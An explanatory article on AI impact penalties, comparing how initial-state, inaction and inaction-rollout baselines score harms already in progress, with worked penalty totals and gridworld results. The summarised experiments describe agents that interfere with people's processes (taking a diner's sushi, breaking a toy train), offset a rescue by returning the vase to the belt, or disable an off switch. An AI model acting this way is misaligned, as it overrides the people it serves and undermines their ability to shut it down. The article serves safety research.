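# How initial-state, stepwise-inaction and inaction-rollout baselines score harms already in progress

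## What does it mean to charge an AI for a harm already under way?

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings. AI safety researchers developed such penalties to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two standard examples: an AI that carries a box across a room should not break vases on the way, and one that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily.

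The penalty measures change by comparing the actual world with a reference state, called the baseline. In a room where only the AI changes anything, the choice of baseline makes little difference, since an intact vase stays intact in any reasonable reference state. The choice makes a large difference once another agent or a natural process is already doing damage. Suppose a vase is riding towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break. An AI in the room could leave it alone, push it just as it falls, smash it early or save it. The penalty for each of these acts depends on the baseline.

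### States, actions, reward and the no-op

Work on impact penalties uses a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, which describes everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The AI picks an action, the world moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the AI receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

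Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 one step from now and about 0.37 a hundred steps from now. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) interpret the discount factor as the chance that the task continues for another step, so 0.99 means a one per cent chance of ending after each step.

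The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the AI off for that step. In a gridworld, the small simulated grid where researchers usually test these penalties, the no-op leaves the robot where it is. In the real world, a car that does nothing for a moment on a winding road may crash. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" has no clear definition in the real world, and she counted this among the obstacles to using the method there.

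The comparison with a no-op has nevertheless carried over to current software agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for pricing these agents' actions. Under this scheme, an action has side effects if, compared with a no-op, it changes the odds of what happens to certain external things, such as ledgers, databases or messages to third parties, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change. For example, sending an email has side effects, but internal reasoning does not.

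### The penalised reward

At each step t, the AI receives its ordinary reward r less a penalty:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and sₜ₊₁ is the actual state that follows. The baseline state for the same moment is s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d turns the difference between these two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task. Because the AI is penalized at every step, how long a deviation lasts can matter as much as its size.

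Designers want a general penalty on change because they can usually state a task briefly but cannot list everything the AI should leave alone while doing it. In practice, they patch the reward each time they see unwanted behaviour, and the patches miss whatever nobody foresaw or observed. The penalty is supposed to cover those cases.

Three papers give different reasons to be suspicious of change in itself. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is a rough proxy for a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point to later tasks. Someone may want to put flowers in the vase tomorrow, and nobody knows today which tasks will come up. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) focus on the designers'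 own mistakes. If designers give a factory robot the wrong reward, they can watch it and correct the reward, but too late to save any expensive machine it has already wrecked.

Krakovna described the work on AXRP as a minimal form of value alignment, since "have little impact" may be easier to convey to an AI than everything that people care about. She also thought a penalty probably couldn't be useful without some information about human preferences. A butterfly's effect on next year's weather and a deliberately steered hurricane are both large physical changes, and we can distinguish them only by what matters to people.

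The AI may still take a penalised action if the reward outweighs the penalty. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, however large the reward. A penalty allows the omelette if the reward is high enough, while still deterring a shortcut through a vase. This depends on β, the penalty's weight, which must be large enough to deter harmful shortcuts but not so large that the AI does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers β in fixed steps may go straight from an idle AI to an unsafe one. Krakovna and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept, for each penalty and test world, the one that did best on a measure of true performance hidden from the AI, so their results show each penalty at its most favourable setting.

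### Three baselines and one addition

A baseline describes what happens by default, which may be good or bad. In a reply to a reader of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) explained that the baseline's role is to filter out effects the AI did not cause. How well it does this depends on where the comparison begins.

The initial-state baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, so s′ₜ = s₀ for every t. Because this baseline stays fixed, changes caused by other agents or natural processes also count as deviations. This can reward interference, which means stopping those agents or processes only to reduce the penalty.

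The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing since the start, taking a no-op at each of the t steps from s₀. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an earlier version in 2017, which compared the world with one in which nobody had ever switched the AI on.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing instead of its last action. It results from applying a single no-op to the actual previous state sₜ₋₁, which includes the effects of the AI's earlier actions. At the next step, the comparison starts from the new state.

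Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline, link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. The initial-state baseline fits a world that was already in good order when the AI arrived. The initial-inaction baseline fits a world in which processes already running will produce good order if left alone. The stepwise-inaction baseline fits a world in which those processes, including people, keep adjusting to whatever the AI does.

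An inaction rollout simulates what happens if the AI does nothing from a given state on. Rollouts are needed because the stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. If an AI drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later, so the actual state shows no breakage. When the vase hits the ground, the baseline also contains a broken vase, because the vase was already falling in the previous state and would have broken even if the AI had done nothing from there. Comparing two rollouts after each action, one from the actual state and one from the stepwise baseline state, catches the delayed effect, because the vase breaks in the first but stays in the AI's hands in the second.

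"Inaction-rollout baseline" is therefore shorthand for the stepwise-inaction baseline with rollouts added, and the rollouts don't supply a separate reference state. Other names also vary between papers. Krakovna and colleagues call the initial-state baseline "starting state" and initial inaction simply "inaction", while *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses the stepwise comparison and its rollouts under "future inaction".

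### Turning a difference into a number

The deviation measures build on reachability, or how easily the AI can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the AI is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. A state that takes twenty steps to reach has a reachability of about 0.82 when γ = 0.99. If γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever reaching y under the best policy.

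The simplest measure is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state s to the baseline state s′:

unreachability(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The unreachability penalty gives every irreversible act the maximum score of 1, even if one act breaks a single vase and another breaks a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in a gridworld where a box blocks the AI's way. The AI can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Neither route allows a return to the exact starting arrangement, so the penalty does not favor the longer one. AIs with this penalty took the short route under all three baselines.

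Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna's group put forward instead, takes in all the states the AI might want to reach:

relative reachability(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from the actual state, and counts the difference only if it is a loss. In a world with ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ = 1, a push that puts two states out of reach scores 0.2, and one that puts six out of reach scores 0.6. In the box test, AIs with this penalty chose the recoverable push under every baseline. The exact measure is computationally demanding because it needs the reachability between every pair of states.

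Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of other reward functions, and V_g(s) stands for the largest discounted total of reward g that the AI could collect from state s if it pursued nothing else. For n such goals:

attainable utility(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one goal per state that gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state. Turner and colleagues first wrote the attainable-utility measure in terms of actions, as the sum over goals of |Q_g(s, a) − Q_g(s, ∅)|, where Q_g(s, a) is the best total for goal g if the AI takes action a now and then pursues g. This version builds in the stepwise baseline, because it compares each action with a no-op from the same state. They then divided the sum by the AI's total ability to pursue the goals after a no-op, so that the goals'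 scale would not matter. In their gridworlds, the goals could be random, and as few as five were enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a proposal for AI systems that accept correction, includes an attainable-utility term that averages the changes over a set of such goals.

The two formulas also differ in which changes they count. Relative reachability counts only losses, because max(…, 0) sets gains to zero. Attainable utility takes the absolute value, so an AI that becomes better able to pursue a goal is penalized as much as one that becomes worse at it. Designers can apply either rule to reachability or attainable utility.

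The case for penalising all changes, rather than only losses, comes from the off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an AI that disables the switch ends up with more options than in the baseline, so a losses-only penalty does not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the initial inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility let the AI disable the switch when they counted only losses, but stopped it when they counted all changes. However, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research, notes that penalising all changes hinders desirable change more than penalising only losses does. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The AI should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. An AI that saves a vase from someone else's conveyor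 belt is in a similar position, because the change it makes is a gain.

### The vase on the belt

One example is enough to compare the baselines. It adapts a gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues in which a vase rides a conveyor belt and breaks when it reaches the end of the belt. In this version, the belt belongs to someone else, and the AI's task has nothing to do with the vase unless stated otherwise. At time 0 the vase is on the belt and intact. If the AI does nothing, the vase stays intact through time 2 and is broken at time 3. The AI could lift the vase off at any point before then.

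A broken vase in place of an intact one counts as a deviation of 1. Relative reachability with γ = 1 would give the share of all states that contain an intact vase, but this changes only the units, and a larger β compensates for it. With β set to 1, the deviation and the charge are the same number. An intact vase on the belt counts the same as one off it as long as the AI can still lift it off, because the states with an intact vase are then still reachable. Only losses count unless stated otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99.

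| Act | What the AI does | Vase breaks at | Without the AI, it breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by | Takes the no-op at every step | time 3 | time 3 |
| Joining in | Pushes the vase at the very step in which it would fall | time 3 | time 3 |
| Speeding up | Smashes the vase now | time 1 | time 3 |
| Rescue | Lifts the vase off the belt | never | time 3 |
| New harm | Smashes a vase that no belt threatens | time 1 | never |

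The new harm is the standard for comparison, because the AI alone causes the vase to break. Speeding up involves the same blow at the same moment, but without it the vase would have stayed intact for only two more steps on the belt, rather than for good. Joining in also breaks a vase with a blow, yet the vase is whole or broken at exactly the same times as when the AI stands by. Of the five acts, only rescue saves a vase that would otherwise have been broken.

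## Does the initial-state baseline charge the AI for harm it did not start?

Yes, the initial-state baseline penalizes the AI for harm it did not start. The penalty depends only on how the current state differs from a fixed initial state, so a vase that breaks later counts as a deviation no matter who or what broke it. An AI that stands by while someone else's conveyor belt drops a vase receives the same penalty at every later step as an AI that knocked a vase off a shelf.

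A penalty that stays the same whatever the AI does cannot influence its choices. The effect on behaviour depends on how the total penalty differs between the actions the AI can take.

### What each act costs

The formula charges the AI at step t for the state that follows, at time t + 1. If the vase is broken from time T onwards, the first charge falls at step T − 1, and the discounted total before scaling by β is:

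γᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a vase that falls off the belt and is broken at time 3 adds a total penalty of 0.9801 / 0.01 = 98.01. If the AI smashes the vase now, it is broken at time 1 and the total penalty is 1 / 0.01 = 100. These totals are calculated from the published definitions, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that nobody mends the vase and that the task goes on indefinitely.

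| Act | Steps with a charge | Discounted total | Difference from standing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by | 2 onwards | 98.01 | none |
| Joining in | 2 onwards | 98.01 | 0 |
| Speeding up | 0 onwards | 100 | 1.99 more |
| Rescue | none | 0 | 98.01 less |
| New harm | 0 onwards | 100 | 100 more |

The last row concerns a vase that no belt threatens, so standing by costs nothing there.

The AI's penalty is 98.01 if it stands by while the vase breaks, and the same if its own push breaks the vase at the moment it would have broken anyway. Smashing the vase now adds 1.99, the penalty for the two steps during which the vase would still have been whole. The added penalty grows with the number of those steps. On a belt one step longer, the penalty for standing by would be 97.03, and smashing the vase now would add 2.97. If the vase had a hundred steps to go, those figures would be 36.97 and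 63.03. Ending the episode after 20 steps lowers the original totals to 16.22 for standing by and 18.21 for smashing, but the gap between them is still 1.99.

Rescue shows by far the largest difference in the table. The baseline penalizes the AI so heavily for damage other people cause that, with β = 1, it would give up any task reward below 98.01 to lift the vase off the belt, although nobody asked it to. If the AI can break the vase but cannot save it, the baseline hardly discourages it from adding to the damage. Any task reward above 1.99 then makes smashing the vase worthwhile, whereas an unthreatened vase would be safe against any reward up to 100.

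### When the process is benign

Saving a vase is usually good, but the same penalty applies to any lasting change, including changes people want. If the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner, every state that contains the sushi becomes unreachable once the diner has eaten it. The calculation gives the same result as it did for the vase, so the AI scores best by taking away the diner's food.

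Krakovna and colleagues formally defined this problem in 2020. They set the task reward to zero, so that the AI receives only the extra reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. An interference incentive exists if some policy then collects more than the default policy of doing nothing. The vase on the belt meets the definition, because with no task the AI does better by rescuing the vase (a total of 0) than by standing by (a total of −98.01).

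Their smallest example has two states. Doing nothing moves the world permanently from the first state to the second, while another action keeps it in the first. The AI earns a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and there is one such task for each state. If both tasks are equally likely and γ = 0.99, then after the first step, keeping the world in the first state earns about 0.985β, compared with 0.495β for letting it move to the second. The AI therefore has an incentive to prevent the move unless the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first. Relative reachability with the initial-state baseline also favors preventing the move here, since the move makes one of the two states permanently unreachable.

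### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test whether trained agents act on this incentive. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent's task is to get to a goal square, which earns a reward of 50 and ends the episode. The agent can go left and then down, which leaves the sushi alone, or it can step into the dish's square on the way, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, and there is no penalty for moving.

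The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimates as the agent gains experience. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and in the last 1,000 the agent always chose the action with the highest estimate. The reported scores are for the value of β, out of eight between 0.1 and 300, that performed best in the final 100 episodes. They are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

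The researchers tested unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility with the initial-state, initial-inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines. They also varied whether distance reduced reachability and whether gains counted as well as losses. The agent estimated reachability from the moves it had seen, but it had a perfect model of what a no-op would do. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant reaching the goal without touching the sushi and 0 meant taking it off the belt.

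With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the initial-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0. With either of the inaction baselines and the same two measures, it scored close to 1. The other design choices made little difference, so the interference came from the baseline.

The equal routes probably explain why the agent without a penalty did not score a full 1, since its reward favoured neither. They also make the test very sensitive, because even a small penalty for eaten sushi can decide which route the agent takes. None of the eight values of β gave a better result than 0, so weakening the penalty within that range did not help. But the experiment could not show how much an agent would give up to interfere.

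The 2020 paper offers some evidence on that point. In its version of Sushi, the route that disturbs the dish is longer than the direct one. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable, with no baseline for what would happen by default, took the longer route and interfered in every episode. Once the researchers added a comparison with doing nothing, it took the direct route. When they estimated the reward with a neural network instead of computing it exactly, agents interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. Here the researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, so the result applies to a heavy weight on future tasks.

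### Why unreachability left the sushi alone

Unreachability was the one measure that did not cause interference with the initial-state baseline. In Sushi, the agent could not get back to the exact starting state whatever it did, so unreachability was at its maximum of 1 on both routes. Taking the dish off the belt did not reduce the penalty, so the agent behaved much as it would have with no penalty. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* likens the result to a fixed penalty for each move and says the agent avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

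Once a penalty reaches its maximum, further damage cannot raise it. Suppose a second vase stands on a shelf near the belt. Each vase can be whole or broken, so there are four possible states, and at the start the AI can reach all of them, since it can break either vase. When the belt drops the first vase, unreachability rises to 1. If the AI then breaks the second, unreachability stays at 1, but relative reachability (with γ = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because one more of the four states is now out of reach.

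In most real environments, something irreversible happens within moments of the AI's arrival, and from then on this penalty would give it no reason to be careful. The AI would still have a reason to hurry, because it receives another penalty of 1 at each step until the episode ends.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in Soko-coin, a set of box-pushing puzzles in which the agent has to collect coins. Coins disappear when collected, so the task itself makes it impossible to return to the starting state. One agent was rewarded for reversibility, the ability to get back to that state. It lost this reward as soon as it picked up a coin, and then pushed boxes against walls, where they stayed stuck, because that was quicker. It caused two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle and three in the three-box puzzle, the same number as an agent with no such reward. An agent rewarded for keeping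 future tasks achievable caused none in the two-box puzzle. In Soko-coin the agent's own task removed the penalty for further irreversible effects, but a conveyor belt or another person could also remove it by making the starting state unreachable.

The unreachability penalty did not always prevent interference, either. In an earlier version of the gridworld, which had no goal square and no reward, an agent penalised for losing reversibility took the sushi off the belt, according to a Future of Life Institute article. The researchers later added the rewarded goal because training without reward had not stabilised. The measure's good result in Sushi therefore seems to depend on the details of the test, and it would be unwise to count it in the measure's favour.

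### The pallet experiment

Turner and colleagues found the same problem with attainable utility in a separate set of experiments. They ran an ablation study, which changes one design choice at a time to see what each contributes. It used five gridworlds:

- In Options, a crate blocks the way, and the agent can wedge it permanently into a corner.
- In Damage, a human paces across the agent's path.
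- In Correction, the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise turn it off.
- In Offset, the agent has to rescue a vase and then leave it alone.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent can block it.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect that the gridworld was designed to test, it lost 2 points from a separate performance score that it never saw. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps.

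The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The penalty's weight, which Turner and colleagues call λ instead of β, was 0.67, and the discount factor was 0.996. A learning agent first spent 6,000 episodes estimating how well it could pursue each goal from each state. Most of the variants then used these estimates to plan up to nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. For each action, the initial-state variant calculated how well it could pursue the 30 goals if it took that action and then waited until step nine, and compared this with how well it could pursue them at the start.

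Of the seven agents in the study, only the initial-state variant stopped the pallet. The other six included a standard learner with no penalty, attainable utility with each of the inaction baselines, and relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. A later write-up, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, says the test checks whether an agent tries to stop everything going on in the world, including effects it did not cause.

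Turner and colleagues counted stopping the pallet as a failure because they were imagining a factory, where a robot should not get in the workers' way. If the pallet had been a runaway load about to hit someone, stopping it would have saved that person. The penalty does not distinguish between these cases, because the auxiliary goals are random and the comparison measures only how the agent's abilities have changed since the start.

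The two research groups wrote their code separately, which makes their agreement on interference more convincing. Their results differed on the off switch. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the initial-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent with the initial-state variant disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1.

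### A larger world that keeps changing

Both experiments involved a single moving object. SafeLife, a test environment from the non-profit Partnership on AI, contains far more activity. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent can add or remove cells, and its task is to build patterns in marked places or remove red ones. It should leave existing green patterns unchanged. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random growth without the agent's help.

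Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes agents trained with a penalty for every cell that changed from its starting state. On boards where nothing moved by itself, an agent clearing red patterns removed most of them without harming the green ones, though more slowly than an agent with no penalty. An agent with a building task became so cautious that it wandered without finishing.

On boards with spawners, the agent destroyed the spawners first, to stop the yellow growth around them. It then turned to the red cells but did not remove them safely, because it had learned to pay more attention to the yellow cells than to the green ones. Penalizing the agent for changes it had not caused distracted it from damage it was causing. This drawback does not appear in the calculations for a single vase, where the AI has nothing else to protect.

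Such a crude penalty is at least easy to compute because, as Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0*, a starting-state baseline needs no simulation. However, they scored their agents by comparing the final board with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### When the starting state deserves protection

The initial-state baseline assumes that the world is already in good order. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that this may often be true because people have usually lived or worked in a place for some time before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably taken care to walk around it, and the robot should avoid it too, even if nobody mentions it.

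The argument works well for the vase, but with this baseline an AI may also do new harm to stop a harmless change. In one of the paper's tests, a robot had to reach a door in a room where a toy train was running along a track, and the train would break if the robot stepped on it. One version of the robot received a penalty for any difference from the starting state, including the train's position, so it immediately broke the train to keep it in one place.

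Shah and colleagues proposed using the starting state as evidence of what people want. Their method infers which preferences would have led a person to leave the room as the robot found it. In the train test, it inferred that broken trains were bad and that the train's position did not matter, so the robot walked around the train. Krakovna and colleagues had expected this method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. That interference did not occur in the train test, but the result only partly addresses their concern, because nobody in the room was using anything up the way the diner uses up the sushi.

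The method can also miss preferences. When it was given the person's starting point, it inferred nothing about a vase far from her route, and the robot broke the vase. The researchers add that the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not arrange for it to be there.

The assumption behind the baseline fails most obviously when people want a process to continue. A restaurant owner may like the restaurant exactly as it is when the AI starts, but that includes the belt moving and the customers eating. Turner and colleagues mention the hands of a clock, whose movement the baseline would penalize.

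A good starting state may also need maintenance. In another test by Shah and colleagues, the toy train stopped after ten steps unless someone gave it a fresh battery, and the supply of batteries was limited. The robot penalized for differences from the starting state treated using up a battery as a side effect, so it let the train run down when its task reward did not include the train.

The assumption also fails when harm has begun before the AI arrives. Suppose someone switches the AI on three steps later, when the vase from the belt is already on the floor. The starting state now contains a broken vase, so the AI's penalty for standing by is 0 instead of 98.01. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, it would even penalize the AI for mending the vase. The belt and its owner have done the same thing in both cases, so the penalty differs only because the AI started later.

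## What changes when the comparison is with a world where the AI never acted?

The penalty for standing by disappears, whether someone switches the AI on before or after the vase falls. The initial inaction baseline is the world where the AI has taken only no-ops. In that world, the belt still runs and the vase breaks at time 3. When the real vase breaks at the same time, the two worlds match and the penalty is zero.

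### What each act costs

With the same vase, formula and discount factor as before, the totals are:

| Act | Total if only losses count | Total if all changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by | 0 | 0 |
| Joining in | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding up | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Rescue | 0 | 98.01 |
| New harm | 100 | 100 |

Smashing the vase now incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, because the vase is still intact in the baseline at times 1 and 2. From time 3 on, the vase is broken in the baseline too, so the penalty stops.

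Switching from the initial-state baseline to the inaction baseline changes only the penalty for rescue, relative to doing nothing. With the initial-state baseline, the AI's penalty was 98.01 lower if it rescued the vase than if it did nothing. With the inaction baseline, the penalty for rescue is either the same as for doing nothing or 98.01 higher. The inaction baseline therefore removes the incentive to interfere, but it protects a doomed vase no better than the initial-state baseline did.

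The penalty also depends on the time step. A broken vase adds a penalty of 1 at time 2 and none at time 3, even if the room looks the same at both times, so the AI has to keep track of how many steps have passed. Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested drawing one baseline state at random from the sequence of no-ops and using it throughout. In the running example, if the draw came from time 1 or 2, the baseline would always contain an intact vase, and the AI would again be penalized 98.01 for standing by. She also suggested a single penalty at the start, which compares a whole run of the AI's policy with a whole run of no-ops.

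### How a charge on rescue leads to offsetting

Now suppose the AI's task is to save the vase. It receives a reward of 50 once, when it lifts the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If all changes count, the AI receives a penalty of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole and the baseline vase is broken. Keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 16.22, which leaves a score of 33.78. If the AI puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks at time 5, the penalty applies for only two steps and the score is 48.05. Without a time limit, keeping the vase safe would score -48.01, so the AI would do better to ignore its task than to complete it and leave the vase safe. Saving the vase and then letting it break would still score 48.05.

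Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behaviour in 2018 with a gridworld called Vase, which had the same reward and episode length and no penalty for moving. They trained the agents as they had for Sushi. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, where 1 meant leaving the vase off the belt and 0 meant putting it back. Agents with the initial-state baseline also did well, since the vase was whole at the start. With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure:

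| Measure | Losses only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | put back | put back |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | kept | put back |
| Attainable utility, γ = 0.99 | sometimes kept | put back |

With unreachability, as with losses-only relative reachability, the agent put the vase back when the measure counted distance and kept it otherwise.

When all changes counted, the agents put the vase back because saving it was itself a change. They also did so when only losses counted and reachability was discounted, for a less obvious reason. On AXRP, Krakovna explained that saving the vase makes the world with a broken vase slightly harder to reach. If breaking the vase takes three steps, the reachability of a broken-vase state falls from 1 to about 0.97, which counts as a loss. With γ = 1 there is no such loss, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The researchers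 thought the mixed result for attainable utility probably came from training that had not fully settled.

Even a loss of 0.03 decides what the agent does next, because once it has its reward of 50, nothing in the task discourages it from putting the vase back. For the same reason, a smaller β would not have helped.

Krakovna later grew less keen on the test. In an early version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back. She came to think the reward was badly designed because it rewarded the agent for taking the vase off the belt, rather than for keeping it intact.

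Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in their Offset gridworld, where the agent earned 1 for moving down twice and so saving a vase from vanishing at the eastern wall. Of the seven agents in their ablation study, only the two with the initial inaction baseline put the vase back. One used attainable utility and counted all changes, while the other used relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.996 and counted only losses. With that discount factor, three extra steps reduce reachability by only 0.012, but this was still enough to make the agent put the vase back. None of the seven combined attainable utility, a losses-only rule and this baseline, so the study does not settle the mixed result from Vase.

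Undoing an effect can do more damage than leaving it alone. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have based decisions on a change the AI made long ago. For example, the owner of the saved vase may have filled it with flowers by the time the AI returns it to the belt.

### Can the task reward prevent it?

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the baseline and changing the reward. The AI would earn 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, so breaking it would reduce the AI's total reward. The reward per step has to exceed the penalty, which is β times the deviation. In the running example with all changes counted, a reward of 1 per step only cancels the penalty of 1 per step, and the AI has no preference either way.

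Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the AI accept other damage that comes with the completed task. Some tasks have no completed state, only rewards collected along the way. An AI that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a further difficulty. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the benefit comes afterwards, when patients live longer and do things they otherwise could not. To keep the AI from undoing these effects, a designer would have to list them all in the reward. Krakovna replied that she was not sure how feasible this was.

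Krakovna also proposed restarting the baseline whenever the AI receives a task reward. After the rescue, the no-ops would start from a world in which the vase is whole and off the belt. The AI would then receive no penalty for keeping the vase and the full penalty for smashing it. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completions, and Krakovna called it "a bit hacky". Others have abandoned the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which describes an agent that imagines the consequences of its decisions before acting, uses stepwise inaction so that the agent is not penalized several times for one action.

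### The formal definition of interference

The definition of an interference incentive in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues can be put in symbols. Let π′ be the baseline policy, here the policy of always taking the no-op. Let r_aux be the reward or penalty that the designer adds to the task reward. With the task reward set to zero, the value of a policy π from the starting state is

W_π(s₀) = E[ r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + … ]

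There is an interference incentive if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

An impact penalty with the initial inaction baseline creates no such incentive in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. An AI that does nothing reproduces the baseline exactly, so its deviation is 0 at every step. Deviations are never negative, so no other policy can have a lower one. This holds whether the measure counts only losses or all changes.

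The paper proves the result for its own reward, which pays the AI for keeping possible future tasks achievable. At each step it imagines that the current task ends and a new one begins, with some state as its goal. Two imaginary agents set out for that goal. One starts from the actual state s, and the other, the reference agent, starts from the baseline state s′. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the agents need N(s) and N(s′) steps, the task is worth

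γ^max(N(s), N(s′))

The full reward averages this value over all the goals and multiplies it by β and by 1 − γ, the chance that the current task ends at that step. After time 3, the reference agent can never reach a state with an unbroken vase. The number of steps it needs is therefore infinite, which makes the value of the task 0, so the AI gets no reward for rescuing the vase.

Since max(N(s), N(s′)) is at least N(s′), and γ is less than 1, no policy can get more than γ^N(s′) from a future task. An AI that follows the baseline policy π′ gets exactly that amount, because its actual state is the baseline state. Adding up over all tasks and steps gives W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π.

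In a deterministic world, this reward also produces the same incentives as losses-only relative reachability. For each goal, the reachability penalty is γ^N(s′) minus the value of the task above. The AI cannot influence γ^N(s′), so increasing the task's value reduces the penalty by the same amount.

The guarantee does not rule out offsetting, because the definition sets the task reward to zero and offsetting begins only after a task has given the AI a reason to act. An agent can satisfy the definition and still put the vase back on the belt. A penalty of 98.01 for rescue also satisfies the definition. The proof also gives every step the weight 1 − γ, although the paper gives a final state the weight 1. It therefore does not cover an AI that can end its task at once, while the vase is still on the belt. That AI would receive the full value of future tasks with a whole vase, which is more than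 it would receive by standing by.

### What the gridworlds showed

The researchers compared agents in five gridworlds. Sushi tested for interference, and the other four tested for side effects. In their Vase world, the vase stood on the shortest path to the goal, and there was no belt. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
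|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural-network figures are averages over 50 random seeds.

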